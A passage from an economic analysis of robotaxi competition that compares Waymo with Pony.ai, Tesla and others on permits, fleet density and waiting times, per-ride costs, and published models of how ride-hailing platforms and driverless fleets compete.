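| Pony.ai | 2023, Beijing | About three years | 2,768 cars; 3,500 planned by year-end | Pony AI |
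| Zoox | September 2025, Las Vegas | Five years | Permit for up to 1,000 cars in Nevada | Technopolis News |
| WeRide | November 2025 in Abu Dhabi | Up to five years | Over 1,800 vehicles | 虎嗅网 |
| Tesla | January 2026, Austin | Just over five years | Over 1,300 cars, some perhaps supervised | Kothari |

Insurance prices are better evidence of how good a company's self-driving cars are than its launch date, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates crashes. Pony.ai reported that insuring one of its newest robotaxis costs about 40% as much as insuring a taxi with a driver, down from about 50% in 2025. Pony.ai started three years after Waymo, yet insurers seem to consider its cars much safer than human drivers, at least on the Chinese streets where they run.

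Waymo is unlikely to compete with these Chinese rivals in the United States, because a Commerce Department rule issued in January 2025 bars Chinese companies' automated-driving software from cars of model year 2027 onward. They are already competing abroad. Baidu is testing in London, which Waymo also plans to enter, and Pony.ai began driverless trials with invited passengers in Zagreb in September 2026.

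### Whether carmakers can buy the ability

Even if none of Waymo's rivals matches it by working alone, a supplier could sell them all a good driving system, as Wayve wants to do. Prior reported that Wayve's software learns to drive from data and doesn't need detailed maps made in advance. A carmaker could therefore, in principle, use it in a new city without surveying the streets. Nissan plans to put it in driver-assistance systems from 2027. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most developers train their software on, is helping Mercedes-Benz and Stellantis with their own systems.

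Driver assistance still relies on a person to catch mistakes, so the system Nissan ordered isn't comparable to Waymo's service. Wayve's robotaxi trials with Uber, planned for late 2026, will be a more relevant test. Axios estimated in April that most of Uber's self-driving suppliers were still a couple of years behind Waymo.

Pony.ai already sells what Wayve is promising. It delivers complete robotaxis to partners who own the fleets, then collects licence fees and a share of the fares. 虎嗅网 reported that those deliveries were the main reason its product revenue more than doubled in the first nine months of 2026, to 46.6% of the total. The publication doubts that the growth will last, because partners who get too few riders won't order again. But the orders so far show that a fleet owner, at least outside America, can buy driverless cars without spending a decade developing them.

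To keep its lead over carmakers, Waymo has to stay ahead of the best supplier. If five suppliers each have a 30% chance of matching Waymo's present standard by 2030, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%. The figure would be lower if the same obstacle held them all back, as happened to developers in the 2010s. Waymo could also license its own software, which The Economist compared with Google's Android. It would then earn money from rivals' cars, but would also help them compete with its own.

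### Permits as an advantage and a risk

A company can't make money from a good driving system where the law forbids its use, and American rules for robotaxis vary by state. California has two agencies that regulate them, while some other states in effect ban them, according to The Economist. Most of Tesla's robotaxis operate in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions. Waymo's long record of driverless operation helps it in stricter places, because regulators want evidence that a newcomer has had little chance to collect.

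A permit can also keep rivals out of a valuable location. Pony.ai is the only company that offers paid driverless rides at Shenzhen's airport. But such positions may not last. 虎嗅网 argued that Pony.ai does not have exclusive access to city permits, busy districts, carmakers' production or outside investment, and that its competitors are expanding too.

Companies also try to influence the rules for new entrants. IT之家's *Waymo计划独立进入两地Robotaxi市场，放弃与Uber合作* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that in New Jersey, Uber proposed that people should drive at least 85% of a platform's trips during a three-year pilot, while Waymo favoured high permit fees for new operators. Uber's rule would protect its network of drivers. Waymo would presumably have to pay the fee itself, but it could afford it far more easily than a small developer. A $1 million fee would cost $1,000 per car for a fleet of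 1,000 and $20,000 per car for a fleet of 50. Waymo's managers would have less reason to want such a fee if they were sure that nobody could match its technology.

A regulator can quickly take away part of a permit. California banned Waymo's cars from freeways on 11 November, six days after the construction-zone incident, and called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Rides on city streets continued. Before Waymo can return to the freeways, it must also show that its cars respond safely to emergency vehicles.

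The order applied only to California, but Waymo stopped its freeway rides everywhere, including Phoenix and Miami, Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Herger cites estimates that more than 2,100 of Waymo's cars, over half its fleet, are in the San Francisco and Los Angeles areas, and that California supplies about two-thirds of its rides. A full suspension in California, like the one that stopped Cruise, would therefore hurt Waymo far more than the freeway ban, while Tesla would lose few of its driverless rides.

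The ban could help Waymo's rivals, who now know which fault to fix before they apply to drive on freeways and did not have to discover it themselves. It could also hurt them, because California may demand the same proof from everyone, and a developer with few freeway miles would find it harder to supply.

### What happened to earlier pioneers

*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) reviews the theory and identifies three main ways an early company can stay ahead: it can keep a technological lead through experience or patents, take scarce assets before others arrive, or win customers who would find it expensive or difficult to switch. Waymo's data contributes to a technological lead, and its permits are a scarce asset. But later companies can copy the pioneer, avoid its mistakes and wait until the best technology is clear, while the pioneer may be slow to abandon what it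 has built. Waymo could have this problem with its expensive sensors if Tesla's cameras turn out to be good enough.

Copying usually takes time and money too. Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner studied 48 new products in *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981) and found that imitators needed on average about 70% of the original development time and 65% of the cost. Google's project started in 2009 and took nearly twelve years to offer driverless rides to the public. Pony.ai, founded at the end of 2016, took less than seven years, or under 60% as long. But Zoox took about eleven, so later entrants aren't always much faster.

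Following the leader may also cost much less. Pony.ai's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was $68.7 million, about a thirtieth of the loss at Alphabet's Other Bets, though lower Chinese wages and Alphabet's other projects account for some of that difference. Pony.ai and WeRide are both still losing money, as 红星资本局's *Robotaxi双子星三季报* (2026) reported, so investors could withdraw before either becomes a lasting competitor.

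In *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis used reports published when each market was developing to study about 500 brands in 50 product categories. Earlier studies had found that pioneers held large market shares, but they surveyed only surviving companies, which left out failed pioneers and let successful latecomers describe themselves as pioneers. Golder and Tellis found that almost half of the true pioneers had failed, their average market share was 10%, and they led only 11% of the categories. The companies that became early leaders had entered 13 years after the pioneer on average, which would be 2033 if counted from Waymo's public launch.

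Those figures probably make Waymo's position look weaker than it is. Most of the products in the sample were consumer goods such as nappies and soft drinks, which other companies could copy without years of safety testing. Waymo has also outlasted Uber, Ford and GM, which gave up, and it has a rich parent company, whereas many of the pioneers in the sample were small companies that ran out of money. Still, an investor should need strong evidence before assuming that the first company in a market will dominate it, and Waymo's lead over Tesla and Pony.ai doesn't look large enough to provide it.

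A lead of two or three years is also worth less than it may seem. With the 8% discount rate and 3% growth used earlier for a mature company, the first three years of profit make up only 13% of its value, and the first five 21%. The share would be even smaller for a company like Waymo, which is losing money and expects most of its profit in the 2030s. If rivals' cars become as good as Waymo's around 2029, its lead will have been worth much more than this small share only if Waymo has used the time to gain an advantage that better software can't take away, such as a fleet large enough to offer the shortest waits in each city.

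## Whether a larger fleet wins the city

A company with more cars in a city usually has one closer to the passenger. How well this advantage would protect Waymo depends on how quickly the benefit of adding cars shrinks as the fleet grows, and on whether riders keep using a smaller company.

### How much closer the nearest car gets

Suppose n idle cars stand at random places in a city of area A. A circle of radius x around a passenger covers πx² square miles, and each square mile holds n/A idle cars on average, so the chance that the circle is empty is e^(−πx²n/A). Adding up this chance over all values of x gives the expected straight-line distance to the nearest car:

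distance = 0.5 × √(A/n)

Because of the square root, a company needs four times as many idle cars to halve the distance. On a grid of streets, the 0.5 in the formula becomes about 0.63. The table applies the formula to a city of 50 square miles where cars drive to pickups along a street grid at 12 miles an hour.

| Idle cars | Straight-line distance | Drive to the passenger | Time saved per extra car |
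|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Half a mile | 3.1 minutes | – |
| 200 | A quarter of a mile | 1.6 minutes | 0.6 seconds |
| 800 | An eighth of a mile | 0.8 minutes | 0.08 seconds |

Going from 50 idle cars to 200 shortens each passenger's wait by about a minute and a half. Adding another 600 shortens it by only 47 more seconds, which many passengers would spend getting ready to leave anyway.

Kolesar and Blum (1973) confirmed the rule for fire engines with theory, simulations and measurements in *Square Root Laws for the Fire Engine Response Distances*. In *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Engine Travel Times*, Kolesar (1975) then subtracted the engines already out on calls, since only free ones can respond. Robotaxi pickup times likewise depend on the number of free cars, so a fleet of 1,000 with 950 busy has the same pickup times as a fleet of 100 with 50 busy.

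The effect is also local, because Waymo's cars in Phoenix do nothing for a passenger in San Francisco. If a national leader enters a new city with 50 cars, its passengers wait as long as those of any other company with 50 cars there. In the San Francisco area, Waymo has roughly 1,200 cars over about 330 square miles. If half of each fleet is idle, the formula gives an average drive to the passenger of 2.3 minutes for Waymo and 4.7 minutes for a rival with 300 cars. If both fleets grew fourfold, those drives would fall to 1.2 and 2.3 minutes, halving Waymo's advantage in waiting time even though it would still have four times as many cars.

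### Why Lyft survived beside Uber

Uber has had a large lead over Lyft for years, so comparing them tests whether density lets a leader take the whole market. Rosaia (2024), in *Competing Platforms and Transport Equilibrium*, tracked the idle drivers of two platforms across most of New York for two months in 2019. The larger platform, evidently Uber, had about 75% of the trips. It had 25 idle drivers per square mile and the smaller one had 14.5. The formula puts the larger platform's nearest car about 200 feet closer, a distance that takes 19 seconds to drive at 7.5 miles an hour. Actual waits averaged 3.4 minutes on the larger platform and 3.7 on the smaller, a gap of 18 seconds.

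The match is this close partly by luck, because drivers don't spread out at random. Rosaia also estimated that doubling the idle drivers in an area halves the wait, a stronger effect than the square root implies. Still, a passenger choosing between the apps would hardly have noticed the difference in waits, and average fares were within ten cents. The companies' shares of the New York market have stayed near 75% and 25% since 2019.

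The smaller platform's disadvantage was that its drivers carried passengers for only 46% of their working hours, compared with 56% on the larger platform. The gap was widest in the Bronx, where the smaller platform was weakest, with 14% of trips. Its drivers there were busy 34% of the time, compared with 51% on the larger platform, and its passengers waited 4.3 minutes, compared with 3.5. In Brooklyn, where it had a third of the trips, the two platforms were nearly level.

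Multi-homing helped the smaller platform survive. Half of New York's drivers took trips from both platforms in July 2019, so Lyft could recruit people who already had a car and a licence to carry passengers. But by matching drivers' positions, Rosaia found that they were available on both apps for less than 5% of their idle time. Some could have reached a nearby passenger sooner but never saw the request because it went to the other app.

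Rosaia simulated two ways to end this waste. A merger would cut ride-hailing traffic by about 10%, but the merged company would raise fares, and riders would lose around $80 million a year. If the companies stayed separate but every idle driver could receive requests from both, traffic would fall by 7.5%, fares would drop and the platforms' profits would rise. Separate companies could therefore get most of the efficiency of one large network by sharing drivers.

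Most riders use only one app. Chitla, Cohen and colleagues studied about 156,000 riders over a year in *Customers’ Multihoming Behavior in Ride-Hailing* and found that 57% used only Uber, 27% used only Lyft and 17% used both. Occasional riders lower the last figure, since someone who takes one trip can use only one app. Among people with at least six rides, 35% used both apps, and these riders took 42% of the group's rides. The odds of switching were about 50% higher for airport trips, and riders switched less as they gained experience.

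A company with three-quarters of the idle cars has the nearest one about three-quarters of the time. Riders who check both apps and take the closer car will therefore give it about three-quarters of their trips, in proportion to its share of the cars. Riders who open one app and care only about waiting will all pick the larger company. The market tips towards one winner only if many riders choose this second way and the difference in waits is large enough for them to notice. In New York many riders used one app, but the difference in waits was 18 seconds.

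### What changes when the company owns the cars

A new robotaxi operator can't attract a rival's idle cars the way Uber can attract drivers who have waited too long on Lyft, so it has to buy its own fleet before it has many riders. In the 50-square-mile city, a fleet of 100 cars with half of them idle would reach riders in about three minutes on average. At $50,000 each, the cars would cost $5 million, which is little for a company that has already spent billions on a driving system, but keeping them busy is harder than buying them.

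If two robotaxi fleets had the same utilisation rates as the New York platforms, 56% and 46%, the smaller fleet would need 22% more car time for each ride. The company would bear the cost of that time itself, because it has no drivers to bear it, so it would have to accept a lower profit on each ride or charge more and lose riders.

Owning the cars also gives a company more reason to keep some of them idle. In a theoretical model by the economists Bryan and Gans, idle time falls to zero when drivers and riders both use more than one platform, because each platform's spending on idle drivers partly benefits its rival. A robotaxi company keeps the benefit of its own idle cars. Competing robotaxi companies may therefore try to offer shorter waits by deploying more cars than they need, which would please riders but reduce profits.

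Comparing Waymo's cities gives a rough check on whether a denser fleet keeps each car busier. According to a 2026 report from the Eno Center, a transport research group, San Francisco has the most robotaxis, but each car there gives about as many rides a day as in Los Angeles and fewer than in Phoenix or Austin. Austin, where riders book Waymo's cars through Uber, has the most rides per car. This suggests that the number of riders who can see a car on their app matters at least as much as the number of cars around it. It doesn't disprove the density effect, because Waymo may have added cars in San Francisco until the extra ones were less busy.

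### When robotaxis and human drivers share a city

Robotaxis in America compete mostly with human drivers for now. Lian and van Ryzin (2025) model this competition in *Capturing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles in Ride Hailing*. In their model, the owners of driverless cars decide how many to buy before they know the demand, which varies from hour to hour. Human drivers work only when they expect to earn enough. Adding idle cars shortens pickup times, but slightly less than under the square-root rule. In the New York example, doubling the idle cars cuts the pickup time by 24% instead of 29%.

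The model covers four arrangements. Robotaxis and human drivers either share one dispatch system or use separate apps, and the robotaxis belong either to a single company or to many small owners who compete until none makes a profit. The table gives Lian and van Ryzin's results for New York. Riders' benefit is the most they would pay minus what they do pay, measured relative to a city with only human drivers.

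| Arrangement | Average fare per hour of riding | Riders' benefit | Robotaxi profit per hour | Human drivers at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared app, one owner | $19 | Up 4% | $48,000 | 2,715 |
| Shared app, many owners | $12 | Up 10% | None | 1,500 |
| Separate apps, one owner | $28 | Down 4% | $114,000 | 553 |
| Separate apps, many owners | $12 | Up 9% | None | 1,194 |

If one company owns all the robotaxis and runs them on a separate app from human drivers, riders do worse than if robotaxis had never arrived, even though the cars are cheaper to run than human drivers. Each rider who switches to robotaxis leaves the drivers' app with fewer trips per square mile. Drivers then spend more time waiting, some quit, and fares on their app must rise for the rest to earn a living. The robotaxi owner can charge more because its only competitor has become worse. The owner is less able to raise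 fares on a shared app, because human drivers there are as busy as the robotaxis and can return when fares go up.

The loss to riders depends on how easily the city can find drivers. In another version of the example, pay has to rise faster to attract each extra driver, so human-driven rides are expensive to begin with. In that version, riders gain 7% even from a single owner with its own app. Competition among owners is better for riders in both versions.

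Human drivers do worse whenever robotaxis arrive on a separate app, but they can gain if both share one app. In one example, a city has at most 500 requests an hour, too few for drivers to cover their costs without robotaxis. Adding five or ten robotaxis to the same app makes pickups quick enough for some drivers to earn a living alongside them.

Drivers also keep some of the work at busy times, because a robotaxi costs money even when it's parked. For a single owner on a shared app, buying one more car pays only if the car is needed in more than this share of hours:

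fixed cost per hour / (driver's hourly pay − robotaxi's hourly running cost)

In one of the paper's examples, the share is 57%. A car needed only on Friday and Saturday nights would fall far short of that, so human drivers would take those trips. Cheaper cars lower the share required. Lian and van Ryzin assumed a total cost of $180,000 per car over three years, far more than the newest robotaxis are said to cost.

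Austin and Atlanta resemble the first row of the table, although the model leaves out Uber's share of each fare. San Francisco is closer to the third row. Waymo's plan to end its exclusive arrangement with Uber in 2028 would move Austin and Atlanta towards the third row, where the owner earns more than twice as much. But Tesla also runs robotaxis in Austin, and the model covers no case between a single owner and perfect competition, so it doesn't show how far one serious rival would lower fares.

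Its equations can answer a simpler question, which is how many cars a city wastes by splitting its riders between two fleets. A fleet that serves d rides an hour needs

n = s + d × (w + t)

cars, where s is the number standing idle, w is the pickup time and t is the length of a ride. Adding idle cars raises s but lowers w, so some number of idle cars makes the total as small as possible. The table uses the New York settings of 300 square miles and 25-minute rides, and compares one fleet with two equal ones.

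| Rides an hour | Cars, one fleet | Cars, two fleets | Extra cars | Pickup time, one fleet | Pickup time, two fleets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 189 | 207 | 10% | 14.5 minutes | 17.7 minutes |
| 2,500 | 1,480 | 1,577 | 6.5% | 7.5 minutes | 9.2 minutes |
| 25,000 | 12,690 | 13,187 | 4% | 3.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Demand in the last row is close to that in the New York example. At that level, two fleets would need only 4% more cars than one, and passengers would wait 51 seconds longer. That is a small loss compared with the difference between a $28 fare and a $12 one. In the first row, waits are so long that most people would find another way to travel, and the extra three minutes could easily decide which company survives.

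### When two robotaxi fleets compete

Two papers from 2026 model competition between fleets without human drivers. *Strategic Dispatching Equilibrium under Competition in Multi-Regional Ride-Hailing Markets* (Chen and Geroliminis, 2026) models two companies that divide their cars between a crowded centre and a quieter district. Passengers choose between the companies and public transport based on fares, travel times and waiting times. Fares are fixed, so the companies compete only by choosing where to send their cars.

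A small company puts its whole fleet in the quieter district, where it can do business while avoiding the leader. It also enters the centre once it has 38 of the 500 cars in the market (7.6%), 41 of 300 (13.7%) or 46 of 200 (22.9%). In this example, a newcomer needs about 40 cars to serve the whole city, almost regardless of how large the leader is.

Chen and Geroliminis also found that the two companies' combined profit and the number of rides were highest when the fleets were about equal. Two of the model's assumptions weaken this as evidence for competition. If every robotaxi company is as attractive as the bus, the model assigns two-thirds of travellers to robotaxis when there are two companies, but only half when there is one. A second company therefore attracts new riders even if service doesn't improve. Fares are also fixed, which rules out a price war, the most likely way for two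 equal rivals to lose money.

The other paper, *Deterministic Stackelberg Strategies in Robotaxi Assignment Games* (Caragiannis, Kollias and colleagues, 2026), examines whether it helps to move first. In the game, two companies each have as many cars as there are riders. The leader assigns a car to each rider, the follower sees the assignments and responds, and each rider takes whichever car is closer. The positions of cars and riders come from real morning pickups in New York.

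With 50 riders, a leader that only minimised its cars' total driving distance kept 20 of them. A leader that planned for the follower's response kept about 24 riders out of 50, 53 out of 100 and 115 out of 200. Its share probably rose above half partly because the researchers placed every car and rider at the centre of one of 263 taxi zones, which produces many ties, and the leader wins ties.

Moving first in this game means committing cars a few moments before a rival does, which has little to do with Waymo's five-year head start. The result is useful because the game excludes every other advantage. When fleets are the same size and riders take the closer car, the established company gets roughly half the market. To keep a larger share, it needs more cars or riders who never check the other app. Caragiannis and colleagues left unequal fleets and markets with three or more companies for later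 work.

### How many fleets a city can support

Waiting times put one limit on the number of fleets a city can support. At Waymo's current rate of about 18 rides per car per day, the 100-car fleet in the 50-square-mile city needs 1,800 rides a day. A city with 18,000 rides a day could in principle keep ten such fleets busy, each with pickup times of about three minutes.

Local fixed costs probably set a minimum number of rides that a city needs to support a given number of companies. Suppose each company spends $10 million a year in a city on depots, permits, maps and staff, and a company that is alone there has $6 left from each ride to cover those costs. If competition cuts the $6 to $3 with two companies and $2 with three, then N companies together need N² times as many rides as one, because they split the riders and each earns less per ride. One company would need about 4,600 rides a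 day, two would need a combined 18,300 and three would need 41,100. The dollar figures are illustrative, since no operator publishes its costs by city.

Waymo's 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area give about 21,600 rides a day at the same pace, enough for two companies under these assumptions but not for three. The waiting-time test gives a similar result there because the area is so large that a fleet would need about 660 cars and 12,000 rides a day to offer three-minute pickups across all of it. A newcomer could start with a smaller zone, as the small company does in Chen and Geroliminis's model. Riders who switched from human drivers would also add to the total.

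A single fleet is therefore most likely in a small or spread-out city, where waits are long enough for a few extra minutes to matter and there are too few rides to pay for two sets of depots. A larger city could also end up with one fleet if most riders open only one app, or if regulators keep rivals out. Two fleets can last where rides are plentiful and a fair number of riders compare apps, even if one company does three times as much business as the other, as Uber does in New York. Three or more would need a very large market, low local costs or a shared app. If one app dispatched every company's cars, a newcomer with 40 cars could reach all of the city's riders on its first day, and passengers would get the nearest car whoever owned it.

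## Whether removing the driver makes rides cheaper

The third premise of the argument for one winner is that driverless rides will become much cheaper than rides with a driver. Short waits alone won't win most of a city's riders if the rides cost too much. Most estimates that include a company's central costs still put the cost of a driverless ride well above that of a human-driven one. How soon that changes depends mainly on the price of the cars and how many trips each one makes.

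### What the driver's pay covers

Drivers account for 50 to 70% of the cost of a service like Uber, according to The Economist. On the $20 trip used earlier, most of the $15 left after Uber's share goes to the driver, who uses part of it to pay for the car. Augustin Wegscheider of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) estimates that a personal car costs about $1 a mile to run. Waymo's cars drove almost 8 miles for each ride in the spring of 2026, including empty miles. If a human-driven trip requires as many miles, the car costs about $8 and only $7 pays for the driver's time. Full-time drivers spread the price of a car over more miles, so their time probably accounts for more than $7. A robotaxi company still saves much less than $15 a trip, and it also has to buy sensors and pay remote staff.

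Estimates of a robotaxi's cost per mile differ about sixfold, largely, it seems, because they count different things. McKinsey's *What is a self-driving car?* gives $8.20 for a typical American city with 1,000 cars in operation. Of that, $2.40 covers global costs such as launch teams and central computing, according to McKinsey's *Getting on board with shared autonomous mobility*. Asplund, of the investment research firm Sacra, estimates $1.40 a mile for Waymo, which presumably excludes most global costs. In *Here at Last*, a BCG article, Hagenmaier, Pfaffinger and colleagues (2026) expect American costs to fall to $1.29 a mile (80 cents a kilometre) by 2035.

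| Service | Cost per mile | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing with a driver, 2025 | $2 to $3 | BCG, in The Economist |
| Robotaxi, 2025 | $7 to $9 | BCG, in The Economist |
| Robotaxi, 1,000 cars in a city, 2024 | $8.20 | McKinsey |
| Waymo, 2026 | $1.40 | Asplund |
| Tesla robotaxi, 2026 | $0.81 | Asplund |
| Large American fleet, 2035 | About $1.30 | Hagenmaier and colleagues; McKinsey |

These rough estimates come from two consultancies and a firm that writes for investors, not from operators' published accounts. Hagenmaier and colleagues, including Wegscheider, put today's cost at $5 to $10 a kilometre, or $8 to $16 a mile, but Wegscheider had given The Economist a lower range. For a ride of almost 8 miles, that lower range comes to $55 to $70, while Asplund's figure for Waymo comes to about $11.

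The blog Live in the Future breaks down the yearly cost of keeping one car on the road. The figures are a blogger's calculations, but they show which costs matter most. The table spreads these costs over 18 rides a day, Waymo's current average.

| Cost per ride | Waymo's Jaguar | Waymo's newer van | Tesla Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wear on the car and sensors | $6.66 | $3.81 | $1.71 |
| Insurance | $1.22 | $1.22 | $1.22 |
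| Charging | $0.28 | $0.28 | $0.28 |
| Maintenance | $0.76 | $0.61 | $0.46 |
| Remote staff | $0.28 | $0.28 | None |
| Cleaning and other operations | $0.76 | $0.76 | $0.46 |
| Total | $9.96 | $6.95 | $4.12 |

The car itself is the largest cost in every column. The blog's figure for the newer van assumes a price of $100,000. At $50,000, which Asplund gives as an upper limit, a ride would cost about $5. The Economist reported that American lidar sensors that once sold for $100,000 now cost little more than $1,000. Tesla's total is too low because it leaves out the remote staff Tesla employs, and it applies only to cars without a monitor. In another post, *A Car With No Steering Wheel Will Start Charging Passengers Monday*, Live in the Future estimates that a monitor costs 46 cents a mile, more than all the Model Y's other costs combined.

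Remote staff once looked like a much bigger expense. Ashley Nunes and Kristen Hernandez estimated that a robotaxi in San Francisco would cost three times as much per mile as owning an older car, according to Axios' *Parsing the profit formula for robotaxis* (2019). They thought robotaxis could match the older car only if remote operators earned well below the minimum wage. But Waymo's cars in California now need help only about once every 206 miles. A car that drives 120 miles a day, as in the blog's figures, would need help about 213 times a year. The blog's allowance for remote help therefore comes to nearly $9 each time, which should easily pay for a few minutes' work.

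The blog's list omits depots, mapping and engineering. Hagenmaier and colleagues estimate that a company spends $15 million to $30 million to start a commercial service in a new American city and then adds only 250 to 300 cars a year. If 300 cars each give 18 rides a day, they give almost 2 million rides a year, so recovering a $20 million launch cost over five years would add about $2 to each ride.

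Empty driving raises the cost per passenger further. In February 2026, Molla's *Uber has some autonomous ride-hailing lessons for Tesla* reported an analysis of Californian data which found that Waymo's cars drive roughly 30% of their miles while waiting between trips. If the other 70% all carried passengers, a cost of $1.40 a mile would become $2 per passenger mile. The real figure is higher because the cars also drive empty to each pickup. Rosaia found that human drivers in New York have much the same problem.

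### Who makes a profit, and on what measure

No robotaxi company appears to make a profit after all costs. Some report that fares cover the direct cost of rides in certain cities, and this appears to be true of others.

Asplund estimates that Waymo's contribution margin in San Francisco, the share of fares left after the direct costs of the rides, is about 63%. On a $20 fare, that leaves $12.60 and implies direct costs of $7.40, close to the blog's total for the newer van. But Waymo has to pay for research, new cities and head office out of the $12.60. Hong reports that Other Bets, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier, while its revenue rose only 8%. At $12.60 a ride, Waymo would need about 12.5 million more rides a week to cover a loss of that size, or 23 times its present number. It would actually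 need fewer because other businesses in the division cause some of the loss, and it could reduce the number further by spending less on research.

Hagenmaier and colleagues estimate that an operator needs 15,000 to 20,000 cars, probably across 10 to 15 cities, to break even on its operations. Waymo's plan for 2027 would take it to that size. But a large fleet alone might not be enough, because the BCG article forecasts that operating costs will take about seven years to fall to the level of fares.

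Pony.ai says its newest robotaxis break even in two Chinese cities on unit economics, which compares what a car earns with what that car costs. The company announced this for Guangzhou only two weeks after the cars began commercial service there, when each was completing 23 orders a day, according to Gasgoo's *Pony.ai Gen-7 Robotaxi Achieves Major Profitability Milestone, Targets Tripling Fleet Next Year*. AutoTechInsight's *Pony.ai achieves Gen-7 robo-taxi unit economics breakeven in Shenzhen* reported the same for the second city. Each car in Guangzhou earned 299 yuan (about $42) a day, according to Briefly's *Is There a Path for Pony AI to Achieve Profitability?*. That is less than $2 an order, so Pony.ai's costs must be far below Waymo's. Drivers in China also cost little, so replacing them saves less.

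Two weeks is a short test, and early riders may have come out of curiosity, though the same result in Shenzhen makes the claim more credible. Pony.ai as a whole still loses money. According to Briefly, its net loss grew from $42.1 million in the third quarter of 2024 to $61.6 million a year later, while its research spending rose by almost 80%. Its robotaxi revenue has since grown to $12.1 million in the second quarter of 2026, almost eight times as much as a year earlier, according to AutoTechInsight.

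### Why a fleet built for rush hour stands idle

Suppose a robotaxi costs $120 a day whether or not it carries anyone, plus $6 for each trip. If it makes n trips a day, each one costs

$6 + $120 / n

That is $11 a trip at 24 trips a day, $12.67 at Waymo's current 18, and $18 at 10. The $120 a day is plausible because it falls between the blog's estimates for insurance and wear on the car, which are $142 a day for the Jaguar and $90 for the newer van.

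A company can't just choose 24 trips, because demand changes through the day. Asplund puts demand in the busiest hours at about four times demand in the quietest. A hypothetical city might keep 100 cars busy for eight hours at night, 200 for twelve hours of the day and 400 for four rush hours, with each busy car making 1.5 trips an hour. This example leaves out time for charging and cleaning.

| Cars | Busy hours a day | Trips per car | Cost per trip |
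|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 24 | 36 | $9.33 |
| Next 100 | 16 | 24 | $11.00 |
| Last 200 | 4 | 6 | $26.00 |

The whole fleet averages 18 trips per car at $12.67 a trip, which is less than the $15 a driver charges. But half the cars stand idle for 20 hours a day. If the company bought only 200 cars and used drivers for the extra rush-hour trips, about one trip in six, the average cost would fall to $10.83. Drivers usually want more money at busy times, but buying more cars would be cheaper only if they charged over $26 a trip.

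According to Asplund, Waymo runs small fleets that serve the busiest times and places, and so avoids owning many cars like the last 200. Asplund estimates its utilisation at about 35%, compared with 55% for Uber. Yet Stocktwits' *Uber COO Says Robotaxi Tech Is Largely Ready* reported that Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said the average Waymo on Uber's app in Austin is busier than 99% of Uber's drivers there. Both can be true, because a car is available at night while a driver goes home. A car that is busy for 35% of a 24-hour day carries passengers for 8.4 hours, while a driver who is busy for 55% of an eight-hour shift carries them for 4.4 hours. Macdonald still thought that "the economics don't work today" because the hardware and operations cost too much.

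Uber argues that a shared app solves the problem because robotaxis can meet steady demand while drivers cover the peaks. According to Axios' *Uber sees opportunity, not threat, in robotaxis* (2026), Uber reported that robotaxis on its app in Austin and Atlanta made 30% more trips a day than those on robotaxi-only apps, with waits 25% shorter. In the example, 30% more trips would reduce the cost from $12.67 to $11.13, not counting Uber's share of the fare. Uber has an interest in the comparison, and differences between cities could explain part of the gain.

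In *Of Shared Roadways, Platforms, and Benefits*, a paper for the Eno Center, Truslow and Higgins (2026) also favour mixed networks. They add that drivers can keep a service running when an outage or an unfamiliar situation stops the robotaxis. They expect the minority of drivers who work full time to lose the most, because these drivers depend on the quieter hours that robotaxis can cover cheaply.

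### Noh, Tunca and Xu's game

A mixed network may be cheapest for a city, but Waymo and Uber each want to earn as much as they can. *Evolution of Ride Services* (Noh, Tunca and Xu, 2026) studies competition between a ride-hailing platform and a company that owns its driverless cars.

Riders care about both the fare and the wait, and they can also travel another way. The ride-hailing platform controls its supply of drivers through its commission, the share of each fare that it keeps. If it takes less, driving pays better and more drivers come to work. The robotaxi company has to buy cars with its own money before they can earn anything. The platform can respond to the robotaxi company much faster than the robotaxi company can respond to it, because changing a commission takes moments and building a fleet takes months.

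Noh and colleagues find that in large markets, the ride-hailing platform in many cases wins a larger market share and more profit, even if its rides cost more to provide. It also charges more than its robotaxi rival and offers shorter waits. Maryland Smith Research's *Why Uber's Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026) attributes this partly to the greater risk a robotaxi company takes when it cuts fares. It may never recover what it paid for its cars, whereas a platform would earn less.

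If a price war lowers the fare from $20 to $16 in the earlier example, Uber can cut its commission from 25% to 10% and still pay the driver $14.40. At that fare, a robotaxi company earns $3.33 a trip if its cars make 18 trips a day, but loses $2 a trip if they make only 10.

Uber's accounts suggest that its position is weaker than this. Its costs now take about $4.50 of the $5 it receives from the trip, and a 10% commission would leave it $1.60. It would have to cut costs quickly or lose money too. Owning its cars can also help the robotaxi company in a price war, because any fare above $6 is better than leaving them parked, while many drivers would stop working long before fares fell that far. Tunay Tunca, one of the authors, cites GM's Cruise as a warning about sunk investment, but Cruise stopped after a crash and the loss of its permits, before it could test a large robotaxi fleet against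 Uber.

In this model, new competition can make customers wait longer. According to Tunca, low fares attract people who would otherwise have taken a bus or driven themselves, and the number of cars doesn't keep up. The total number of cars can even fall when a robotaxi company enters a market that a platform dominates.

Suppose fares fall by $3 and waits grow by four minutes. A rider who values time at $30 an hour loses $2 worth of time and comes out $1 ahead, while one who values it at $60 an hour loses $4 worth and ends up $1 behind. The $3 that existing riders save comes from companies or drivers, so society as a whole gains only from the extra trips and from any saving in the cost of providing rides. Noh and colleagues therefore find that a robotaxi company's entry can lower total welfare when riders are impatient and the company's costs are high.

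### When cheaper rides reduce the platforms' profits

In *Ride-Hailing Platforms* (2022), Auyon Siddiq and Terry Taylor study what happens when competing platforms both gain access to driverless cars. In an earlier draft, a platform decides how many cars to buy, and then it and its rival set fares and drivers' wages. The published paper also considers privately owned cars, and its results depend on who owns the cars and what they cost.

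| Owner and cost of the cars | Platforms' profit | Riders and drivers combined | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms, cheap | Higher | Better off | Better off |
| Platforms, expensive | Lower | Worse off | Worse off |
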